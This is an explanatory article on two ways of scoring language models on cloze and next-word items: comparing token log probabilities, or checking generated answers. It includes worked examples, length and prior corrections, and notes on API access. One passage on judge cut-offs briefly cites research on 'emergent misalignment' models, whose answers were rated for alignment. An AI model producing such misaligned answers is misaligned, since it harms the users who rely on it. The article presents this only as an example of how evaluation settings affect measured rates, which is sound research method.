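# Likelihood-based and generation-based scoring of language models on cloze and next-word tasks

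## Next-word prediction and the two ways to score it

Likelihood-based scoring and generation-based scoring are two ways to measure how well a language model fills a blank in a text or predicts its next word. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In likelihood-based scoring, the evaluator reads those probabilities directly, usually to check whether the correct word is more probable than a wrong one. In generation-based scoring, the evaluator has the model write an answer and compares it with the correct one. Both methods depend on the same probabilities, but they can produce different scores for the same model on the same item.

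### Tokens and probabilities

Language models process text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with the preceding space attached. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from that list. Spaces and capitals count, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens, as OpenAI points out.

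When a model receives a text, it returns a next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, *zᵢ* for each token *i*. The softmax function then turns each raw score into a probability by dividing exp(*zᵢ*) by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over the whole vocabulary.

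*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "The archer released the ..." with two possible endings, "arrow" and "interview". Suppose each ending is a single token and a model returns the following invented probabilities.

| Next token | Probability (invented) | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| arrow | 0.40 | −0.92 |
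| string | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| bow | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| first | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| interview | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| all other tokens together | 0.2999 | |

The last column gives the log probability, using the natural logarithm. A certain event has a log probability of 0, and less likely events have more negative values. Taking logarithms preserves the order of probabilities, so "arrow" ranks above "interview" on either scale.

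Logarithms are useful when an answer is longer than one token. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, and this product becomes tiny for a long sentence. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If a tokenizer splits "crossbow" into "cross" and "bow", and the model gives "cross" a probability of 0.02 and then "bow" a probability of 0.5, the whole word has a probability of 0.01. Its natural log probability is −3.912 plus −0.693, or −4.605.

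### From probabilities to text

A language model's next-token distribution gives a probability for each possible next token, so generating text requires a further procedure. *Text Generation*, university lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes this procedure as a loop. It chooses one token according to the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats these steps until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

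Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. With the invented numbers, it always writes "arrow", and it would still do so if the probability of "arrow" were 0.99 instead of 0.40. The result changes only if another token becomes more probable. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Over many runs, it would write "arrow" about 40 times in 100, "string" about 15 times in 100, and "interview" about once in 10,000.

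Most systems that sample reshape the distribution first. A setting called temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax. Values below 1 favour the leading tokens more strongly, and evaluators set it to 0 to get greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At *p* = 0.6 the example would leave "arrow", "string" and "bow", which total 0.65, and the chance of drawing "arrow" would rise from 40 to about 62 percent. "Interview" could no longer appear, although its probability in the model's own distribution would be unchanged. Biderman and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report these settings along with their scores.

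### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers first create a base model by training it only to predict text from a very large collection. They then usually train it further to follow requests and answer in a chat format, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the first step of this further training still uses next-token prediction, but on requests paired with good answers. Later steps typically adjust the model toward answers people prefer.

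Lambert shows the difference with one unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, replies with a full sentence naming Bush and adds the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name near the start, but a checker that accepts only the bare name would reject the base model's output for the text after the name and Tülu's for putting the name in a full sentence with dates.

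An instruction-tuned model also takes its input in a particular layout, the chat template. The template wraps each message in special tokens that mark it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model receives only the text to continue. With an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator must decide where to put an unfinished sentence. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, puts background information in the user's message and measures the test sentence as the assistant's reply. If an item supplies the opening of a statement, the reply starts with that opening. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities, but the model still computes a next-token distribution, so both ways of scoring remain possible in principle.

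### Cloze items and last-word tasks

A cloze item is a text with a missing word that a person or model must supply. The blank can be anywhere in the text, as in "The archer ___ the arrow" or "The archer released the ___". In a last-word task, the blank is always at the end.

The position of the blank matters because these models predict text from left to right. When the blank is the last word, the next-token distribution after the unfinished text is a prediction for the blank. But in "The archer ___ the arrow", the distribution after "The archer" doesn't take "the arrow" into account. The evaluator can instead insert each candidate into the blank and compare the probabilities of the completed sentences, or describe the gap in a question and ask the model for the missing word.

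Researchers also use "cloze" more loosely, for tasks in which a candidate may be a single word or a much longer continuation. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) includes a story-cloze test in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. Each short story has two possible endings, and the one with the higher log probability per token counts as the model's choice. Biderman and colleagues use the word for an exam-question format in which the prompt gives the question followed by "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the complete answers.

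### One item, two scores

To score the archer sentence by likelihood, the evaluator compares the probabilities of two candidate words. "Arrow" has a probability of 0.40 and "interview" 0.0001, a ratio of 4,000 to 1 or a gap of about 8.3 between the log probabilities, so the model passes. The probabilities of "string", "bow" and every other token don't affect the result, and a model that guessed at random between the two candidates would pass half the time. Some evaluators leave out the wrong candidate and record only the probability of the correct answer. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) uses such a score, adding up the log probabilities of the correct answers over a whole benchmark. The total measures the degree of success but doesn't count right and wrong answers.

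To score the same sentence by generation, the evaluator has the model write a continuation. Greedy decoding produces "arrow", perhaps followed by a full stop and another sentence about the archer. The evaluator extracts the first word, which matches the expected answer, and again records a pass.

Exchanging two of the invented numbers gives "string" a probability of 0.40 and "arrow" 0.15. In the likelihood comparison, "arrow" still beats "interview" by 1,500 to 1. Greedy decoding, however, writes "string", and a checker that accepts only "arrow" records a failure, even though "string" is a sensible thing for an archer to release. Sampling would pass in about 15 runs out of 100. The scores differ because "arrow" competes with only one word in the likelihood comparison but with the entire vocabulary in generation.

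### How the item is put and how the response is read

The evaluator chooses how to present the item as well as how to read the response. A direct prompt contains only the unfinished text, which the model continues. With a question prompt, the evaluator asks the model which word is likely or correct. Much of the literature calls this metalinguistic prompting, because the model receives a question about language. Hu and Levy, for example, give the beginning of the archer sentence and then ask, "What word is more likely to come next: arrow, or interview?"

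The two choices are independent of each other, which gives four ways to test the same item.

| | Response read as a probability | Response read as generated text |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct prompt** | After "The archer released the", compare the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" | Let the model continue "The archer released the" and check whether the first word is "arrow" |
| **Question prompt** | Ask which of the two words is more likely to come next, then compare their probabilities as the answer | Ask the same question, let the model reply, and check whether the reply selects "arrow" |

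Moving down a column changes the text that the model receives, and therefore its distribution over the next word. Hu and Levy observe that a model that handled the question perfectly would give the same next-word probabilities after either prompt, but nothing in how the model is built guarantees this. Unlike the direct prompt, the archer question also helps the model by listing both candidates. A model that would continue the bare sentence with "string" may well choose "arrow" from a list of two. Other question prompts, such as a plain request for the best next word, list no candidates.

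The prompt and the distribution stay the same across a row. The columns differ in the rule that turns the distribution into a result, and in the practical difficulties of handling free text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes, for example, that a model may ignore the permitted responses and write an explanation when the experimenter wanted a choice between two words.

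Many published comparisons change both the prompt and the scoring method, moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compare written answers to multiple-choice questions with the likelihood of plain statements built from the same questions and options. A difference between those two scores could come from the prompt, the scoring method, or both. An extra test in the same paper helps separate these causes by keeping the question and options in the prompt and measuring the likelihood of each option. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also holds the prompt fixed, scoring each option letter by log-likelihood after the same prompt the model had answered in writing. Pasternak instead varies the prompt, presenting each item both as plain text and as a question, and uses probabilities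 to score both versions.

Papers use the word "prompting" for more than one of these methods, which makes the differences easy to miss. In Pasternak and in Hu and Levy, it means a question prompt whose answer the researcher reads as a probability, the bottom left of the table. In Bondielli and colleagues, and in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, it means a question or instruction to which the model writes a reply. Two papers can therefore both report on "prompting versus probabilities" but compare different pairs of cells.

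The choice matters because a low score can lead readers to conclude that a model lacks an ability. Hu and Levy argue that a question prompt tests both whether the model's probabilities favour the right word and whether the model can report that preference when asked. A model may fail only because it cannot report the preference, so a failure does not show that the preference is missing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that likelihood scoring also understates what models can do, since it gives markedly lower results than written answers on every multiple-choice benchmark the paper examines. Some of the paper's written conditions let the model reason before answering, which scoring a fixed candidate does not allow.

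The choice of scoring method often depends on the model and on what access its provider allows. Biderman and colleagues recommend likelihood-based scoring for small models and base models, which may rank candidate answers usefully even if they can't write a well-formed one. They regard generation as closer to the way people use chat systems. But many commercial services return only text or give very limited access to log probabilities. Hu and Levy ran into this problem when OpenAI stopped supplying the log probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, two days before a conference accepted their paper.

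## Scoring candidates by their probability

In the archer example, each candidate was a single token, so the evaluator could read both probabilities from one next-token distribution. Most benchmarks have longer candidates, such as phrases or whole sentences. The evaluator then needs a formula to combine the token probabilities into one score, and different formulas can rank the same candidates differently.

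### From prompt and candidate to a sum

Let *x* be the prompt and *y* a candidate made of *m* tokens, *y₁* to *yₘ*. The basic score is the log probability of the whole candidate after the prompt, where the vertical bar means "given":

log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y₁* | *x*) + log P(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) + … + log P(*yₘ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₘ₋₁*)

Biderman and colleagues explain how an evaluation program gets this sum from a single run of the model. The program joins the prompt and the candidate into one text and leaves off the last token, because nothing after it needs predicting. The model returns a next-token distribution for every position in that text. The program takes the last *m* distributions, looks up the log probability of the corresponding candidate token in each, and adds the *m* numbers. It does the same for every candidate and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

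A question with four options takes at most four runs of the model. A one-token candidate needs no separate run, because the run for any longer candidate already gives the distribution right after the prompt. The method assumes that tokenizing the prompt and candidate separately gives the same tokens as tokenizing them together. Spaces where the two join can make this assumption false.

### Correcting for length

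Each extra token adds a log probability of zero or less, so longer candidates tend to have lower sums. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) has a test item in which the option "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three. The table uses invented log probabilities of −2.0 for "moves" and −0.9 for each token of "stays still". It also includes a longer word, "disappears", which is also assumed to be one token at −2.0.

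| Candidate | Tokens | Bytes, with leading space | Sum | Mean per token | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | 1 | 6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.333 |
| disappears | 1 | 11 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.182 |
| stays still | 3 | 12 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −0.225 |

By the sum, "moves" beats "stays still", with a probability of about 0.135 against 0.067. The mean log probability per token divides the sum by the number of tokens:

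mean score = log P(*y* | *x*) / *m*

By this measure "stays still" wins, at −0.9 against −2.0.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that only the sum of the token log probabilities gives the log probability of the string, and that the mean can overcorrect for length. The paper tested whether models prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, including verbs whose singular takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular always had the higher mean. One likely reason is that the second token of a split word is easy to predict from the first. If the two tokens have log probabilities of −4.0 and −0.1, their mean is −2.05, which is higher than the score of a one-token verb at −3.0, even though the one-token verb is about three times as probable.

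The mean also depends on the tokenizer, because two models may split the same candidate into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the candidate's length in bytes instead avoids this. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one plain English letter, space or punctuation mark.

per-byte score = log P(*y* | *x*) / (number of bytes in *y*)

In the table, "stays still" scores higher per byte than "moves" but lower than "disappears", although "moves" and "disappears" have the same probability and number of tokens. Biderman and colleagues call this score acc_norm in their evaluation software. Several papers describe the same setting as division by characters, which gives the same result for unaccented English.

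### The two formats of Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) uses the per-byte score for one of its two test formats. The benchmark tests everyday knowledge, and more than 350 researchers wrote it for over 100 languages. One part was written directly in each language, and its items have a prompt and two possible solutions. A second part has translated questions with four solutions each.

The evaluator tests base models in the cloze format, computing the log probability of each solution after the prompt and dividing it by the solution's length in bytes. The model passes an item if the correct solution has the higher score. In languages with enough material, the researchers also reduced the influence of length by dropping items whose two solutions differed by more than 25 bytes after conversion to English-equivalent lengths.

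Instruction-tuned models are tested in the generation format. The model receives the item as a request and writes up to 2,048 tokens, and a program scores the reply by string matching. *Global PIQA* recommends this format for most purposes because base models can find the cloze format difficult without worked examples in the prompt. Since the format depends on the kind of model, a difference between cloze and generation results may come from the models rather than the scoring.

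### Correcting for how common a candidate is

Some phrases are probable after almost any text. A prior-corrected score compares the candidate's probability after the prompt with its probability after a neutral context *n*, which leaves out the question:

prior-corrected score = log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *n*)

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) score of a candidate is the natural logarithm of its probability after the question divided by its probability after a neutral context. This score can rank candidates differently from plain probability. For example, if candidate A has a probability of 0.10 after the question and 0.20 after the neutral context, and candidate B has 0.05 and 0.01, then A ranks first by plain probability. But the question halves A's probability and multiplies B's by five, so their PMI scores are ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 5 = 1.61, and B ranks first.

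The result depends on the neutral context. Biderman and colleagues list three choices: an empty string, the special token that marks the start of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found that probabilities without context varied wildly, so they kept a short piece of the task. For the prompt "The bar closed because", their neutral context is the word "because".

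Prior correction also removes much of the effect of length, because the same tokens contribute to both terms. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may work as a rough prior correction. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so a phrase with more tokens is usually rarer.

Researchers who test grammar use a related score for whole sentences, the syntactic log-odds ratio. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that the evaluator subtracts the log frequency of each word from the sentence's log probability and divides the result by the number of words. This reduces the penalty for rare words in a grammatical sentence.

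### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues proposed their version of prior correction to solve a problem they named surface form competition. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, but a multiple-choice question usually lists only one wording of each idea. Other good wordings of the same idea take probability from the listed one.

Their main example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Bathtub" is a good and much more common answer, but it isn't on the list, so any probability the model gives it doesn't count toward "whirlpool bath". *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a hypothetical model answers "Who barks?" with probabilities of 0.3 for "dog", 0.3 for "puppy" and 0.4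 for "cat". If the options are only "dog" and "cat", "cat" scores higher, even though "dog" and "puppy" together have a probability of 0.6.

Wording can have a large effect on a candidate's probability. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-3 to score two explanations of why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second was about 55 times less probable. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes the same effect in current benchmarks, where two equivalent phrasings of an answer can receive different scores and rarer words lower the score.

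Holtzman and colleagues tested their remedy by comparing scoring formulas on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 test sets and no worked examples. Prior correction came first or tied for first on 62.5 to 86.7 percent of the test sets, depending on the model. The table shows accuracy on five of the test sets for the largest GPT-3 model.

| Test set | Sum | Mean per token | Prior-corrected |
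|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The last two rows show that the correction can remove useful information. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are machine-written and often sound strange even without the passage, so it helps to know how natural each ending is on its own. Correct answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases, which a high prior probability helps to identify. Holtzman and colleagues base both explanations on inspecting the items and did not test them in a separate experiment.

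They also tried to remove the competition altogether by reversing the COPA items. The original item gives "The bar closed because" and compares two endings, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed item compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text now has the same length and neutral probability for both options, so all three formulas must select the same option. With the largest GPT-3, all three score 83.6 percent.

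Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason the sum and the mean do worse than prior correction. Their figures support this only in part. If competition had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it. Reversal raised accuracy for four of the eight models, made no difference for one, and lowered it for three, including the two largest. Reversal also changes the wording and the direction of the inference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

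### When competition can change the choice

A later paper worked out how much harm the missing probability can do. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, start from the total probability of the listed options. Let *p₁* be the highest probability among the *k* options and *p₂* the second highest. Synonyms outside the list cannot change the choice when

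1 − (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₖ*) < *p₁* − *p₂*

The left side is the probability of all strings outside the list, and the right side is the gap between the top two options. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so the remaining probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if every other string were a synonym for "puddle", the total for "puddle" would rise only to 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

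The question about barking fails this test. The gap between "cat" and "dog" is only 0.10, while 0.30 of the probability lies outside the list, and adding the probability of "puppy" to "dog" reverses the result. Failing the test doesn't prove that competition changed the answer, since the remaining probability may belong to unrelated strings or to synonyms of the leading option. The test also applies only to plain probabilities, because prior-corrected ratios can exceed 1 and need not sum to 1.

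Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried their own remedy, showing the listed options in the prompt and adding worked examples to move probability onto those options. They tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. With lettered options and one worked example, almost all the probability fell on the permitted answers for every model. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the predictions.

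Higher probability on the answer options did not always come with higher accuracy. On MMLU, accuracy tended to rise with that probability for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 (rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98), but tended to fall for the base models GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B (−0.84 for both).

Another test separated the effect of the options from that of the question. With neither in the prompt, the MMLU options had almost no probability. Listing the options without the question raised their total probability to 67 percent on average, but accuracy stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and total probability by only 3. A model can therefore put most of its probability on the listed options and still rank them badly.

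In the same experiments, prior correction raised accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that an answer that suits many questions has a high neutral probability, so its corrected score is low even when it is right. For base models, they recommend leaving out the options and correcting for the prior. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend showing lettered options and using no correction. Their study had no closely matched pair of base and instruction-tuned models, so it cannot show that instruction tuning itself caused the difference.

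These results are from 2021 and 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested. The inequality holds for any model, but the accuracy figures and the advice based on them need to be checked on newer models.

### Scoring the option labels

Label scoring avoids most problems of length and wording. The prompt gives the question and lists the options with labels, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the labels:

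label score of L = log P(L | question and labelled options)

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, illustrates the multiple-choice format with a question about the main material of the Earth's core. The options are A for basalt, B for iron, C for magma and D for quartz. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:", and B should have the highest. Each letter is a single token, so summing and averaging log-probabilities over tokens give the same score, and one run of the model gives all four scores. The format also allows options such as "none of the above", which only make sense when the prompt lists the other options.

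Label scoring requires the model to connect each letter with the text beside it, and weak base models often score close to chance. A strong model can score much higher with label scoring than with string scoring. Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B answered 93.7 percent of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly with label scoring and 69.0 percent with string scoring.

In a hybrid of these two methods, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores the full text of each one. The model has the permitted wordings in its context and doesn't need to use letters, but differences in length can still affect the result.

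### Scoring a whole statement

An evaluator can also score the complete statement, including the words the candidates share, as with a blank in mid-sentence. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a statement *s* of *N* tokens is

perplexity(*s*) = exp(−log P(*s*) / *N*)

Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model. Suppose the four words "The archer released the" are four tokens with a total log probability of −12.0. With the earlier values for the last word, the statement ending in "arrow" has a total of −12.92 and a perplexity of about 13, while the one ending in "interview" has a total of −21.21 and a perplexity of about 70.

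Perplexity ranks statements by their mean log probability per token. If two statements share their opening and have the same number of tokens, this ranking matches the one given by the sum or mean of the candidates' token log probabilities. If the token counts differ, it can differ from both. For example, a ten-token opening with a total log probability of −30 might be followed by either one token at −2.0 or three tokens at −2.2 each. The first candidate has the higher sum (−2.0 against −6.6) and the higher mean (−2.0 against −2.2). But the whole statement has a perplexity of about 18.3 with the first candidate and 16.7 with the second, so the second ranks higher. Every token in both candidates is more predictable than the opening's average token, and the second candidate lowers the perplexity more because it has three of them.

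Many grammar tests use the total log probability instead. BLiMP, for example, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and the model should give the correct sentence the higher probability. *TokEval* (2026) follows the usual convention and compares the totals even when one sentence has more tokens than the other.

Biderman and colleagues recommend measures such as bits per byte for comparing models with different tokenizers. The evaluator takes the negative log probability of a text, divides it by the natural logarithm of 2 to convert it to bits, and divides again by the number of bytes. "The archer released the arrow" has 29 bytes and scores about 0.64 bits per byte. Scores in different languages still aren't comparable. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin character takes one. If two sentences with the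 same meaning have the same total probability, the one with more bytes gets the lower and apparently better score. This matters less within a single test item, because the candidates normally use the same script.

Masked models, such as BERT, need a different calculation because they predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. The evaluator hides one token at a time and adds up the log probabilities of the correct tokens to get a pseudo-log-likelihood. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that this method gives too high a score to words split into several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one part is easy to guess when the other two are visible. When scoring one part, they therefore also hide the later parts of the same word, which raised the BLiMP score of one model, RoBERTa base, from 85.4 to 86.7 percent.

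### What evaluators do now

No single formula has replaced the others. Gu and colleagues tried four scores (the sum, the mean per token, the sum per character and the prior-corrected score) on 15 base models and chose one for each of ten benchmarks. They use the prior-corrected score for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unusual phrases, and the sum per character for five others, including HellaSwag and MMLU. BoolQ needs no correction because its only answers are "yes" and "no", and WinoGrande needs none because its scored endings are identical, as in the reversed COPA items. Their standard also requires scoring every model by both string and label and reporting the better result. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the same corrections to all eight benchmarks that need one, and uses the uncorrected sum for BLiMP.

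The evaluator must also decide how to turn the scores into a result. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct candidate ranks first. Another measure is the correct candidate's share of the total probability of all the candidates. If the correct answer has probability 0.10 and the only other candidate has 0.05, that share is 0.67. A third measure is the probability of the correct answer alone. The last two measures can show gradual improvement during training, whereas accuracy improves only when the correct answer moves into first place.

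Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared such choices in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, using 26 small base models, each with 2 billion parameters, and three larger ones. They looked for setups whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. For the small models, the score per character won 55 percent of its paired comparisons, a slight advantage. Prior correction gave scores more clearly above chance in 66 percent of comparisons with the small models, but in only 17 percent with the larger ones. This fits the earlier finding that the correction helps strong models less, although three larger models are a small sample.

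The scoring setup can change which model ranks highest. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two setups. One used string scoring without correction and measured accuracy. The other used label scoring, divided each score by the number of characters, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the results, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one difference.

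Published scores for the same model vary for similar reasons. Gu and colleagues collected six results for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge, ranging from 43.2 to 53.7 percent. The sources differed in their scoring formula, prompt format and number of worked examples, and some didn't fully document these choices. *Consistency Without Alignment* reports that its three scoring rules selected the same option only 58.0 percent of the time in one comparison and 63.4 percent in another. Its main results use prior correction, which the researchers chose in advance so that the choice could not depend on which rule scored best.

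## Scoring a generated answer, and when it must match the likelihood score

Generation-based scoring has four steps. A program decodes text from the model, stops the model at some point, extracts the answer from the text and checks it against the correct one. A poor choice at any step can make the program reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

### Decode, stop, extract, check

The evaluator first chooses a decoding method. With sampling, a single answer may not be typical of the model. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the right pronouns for a person. They sampled five continuations of each prompt and found notable variation among them. They had also tried beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, but it often produced highly repetitive text.

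The program also needs a rule for when to stop generating text. It can stop at the model's end token, at a chosen string such as a line break, or at a length limit. If the limit is too short, the text may end before the answer. Subramonian and colleagues allowed 50 tokens because, in a trial with a small Llama model, about 95 percent of the continuations contained a pronoun by then, though the other 5 percent had no pronoun to check. If the limit is too long, a base model may answer the question and then generate another question, and the program may pick up the wrong answer.

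Most programs extract the answer with a search pattern called a regular expression. A rigid pattern can miss a correct answer inside a sentence, such as "The correct answer is (c)", an example from *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026). Biderman and colleagues note that models format their answers differently, so no single pattern works for all of them. A pattern built around a benchmark's original format favours models that write that way. Unless the evaluator publishes the extraction code and the outputs, readers can't tell a badly formatted answer from a wrong one.

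Evaluators try to prevent these failures by putting worked examples in the prompt or requiring a strict format. Raimondi and colleagues prompted commercial models to reply with 0, 1 or 2 inside an answer tag, and marked any other reply wrong. Evaluators can also use structured generation, which blocks any token that would break the required format.

The last step is to check the answer. Exact matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good paraphrase can score badly. For some tasks a program can test the answer, for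 example by running the model's code. Otherwise the evaluator needs human raters, who are slow and expensive, or a second model as a judge, which can also make mistakes.

Scoring with a judge also requires choosing settings, such as cut-offs. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, had a DeepSeek model rate each answer for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. Different cut-offs would have given different misalignment rates for the same answers.

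### Cost, repeatability and closeness to use

Likelihood-based scoring takes at most one run of the model per candidate, while generation needs a new prediction for every token of the answer. One dataset in the pronoun study, RUFF, has 1,800 items for each of four pronouns, or 7,200 in all. To score four candidates per item, the model had to read 28,800 short texts. The researchers also generated ten 50-token continuations per item, or 3.6 million tokens in total. With the largest model, the work on this dataset took about 72 hours.

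Commercial prices also make long answers expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens cost $2. Answers of 500 tokens each would add $25, while one-token answers would add 5 cents.

Likelihood-based scoring is also easier to repeat, because the same model and text should give the same probabilities each time. Raimondi and colleagues give this as a reason for using it, and add that it needs no extraction step. They also argue that it reduces the influence of the options' order and phrasing. This holds for order if the prompt doesn't list the options, but the claim about phrasing is weaker, because rare wording lowers the probability of a correct option, as the work on surface form competition showed.

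Generation is closer to how people use chat systems, but language models have other uses, such as ranking possible transcriptions in some speech recognition programs. Subramonian and colleagues therefore recommend matching the scoring method to the intended use, using probabilities for systems that rank texts and generated answers for those that write them.

CompMath-MCQ has 1,500 new questions in graduate-level computational mathematics, each with three options. Raimondi and colleagues scored open-weight models by the mean log probability per token of each option. They had no access to the commercial models' probabilities, so they scored those models by generation at temperature 0, with all three options in the prompt. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4 percent, and the best commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9 percent. The 1.5-point gap could come from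 the models or from the scoring. Badly formatted replies may also have lowered the commercial scores, but the paper does not report how many there were.

### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the log probability of each token in the model's answer, with a list of probable alternatives for each token. This can be enough for label scoring, if all the option letters appear in the list at the right position. It isn't enough for string scoring, because the evaluator can't submit a candidate such as "interview" and get its log probability back.

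OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not return log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities, along with the temperature and top-p settings, unless they set reasoning effort to "none". That option is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the two strongest models. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't work with OpenAI's older Completions interface, which continues a plain text instead of answering a message.

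A documented option may also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tested four GPT-5 models and got the log probability of the chosen token from all four. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three gave a server error when the developer asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

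Anthropic is more restrictive. Its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK 相容性* (in Chinese), lists the log probability setting as ignored. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding through this route. For Google's Gemini, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, also says the OpenAI-compatible route does not return log probabilities. The reply does not cover Gemini's own interface. Haseeb and Tahir, by contrast, requested the top 20 log probabilities at each token from their DeepSeek judge.

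Without log probabilities, an evaluator can still estimate the probability of an answer by sampling from the model many times and counting how often the answer appears. With 100 samples, an estimate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.05. But a word as improbable as "interview" in the archer example might not appear even once in thousands of samples. If the model reasons before it answers, the samples measure the distribution of answers after that reasoning, which is different from the next-token distribution after the prompt.

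### When the two scores must match

Let *V* be the model's vocabulary and *C* the list of candidates, each of them a single token. Both methods use the same prompt *x*, and the evaluator scores the candidates by plain probability. Then:

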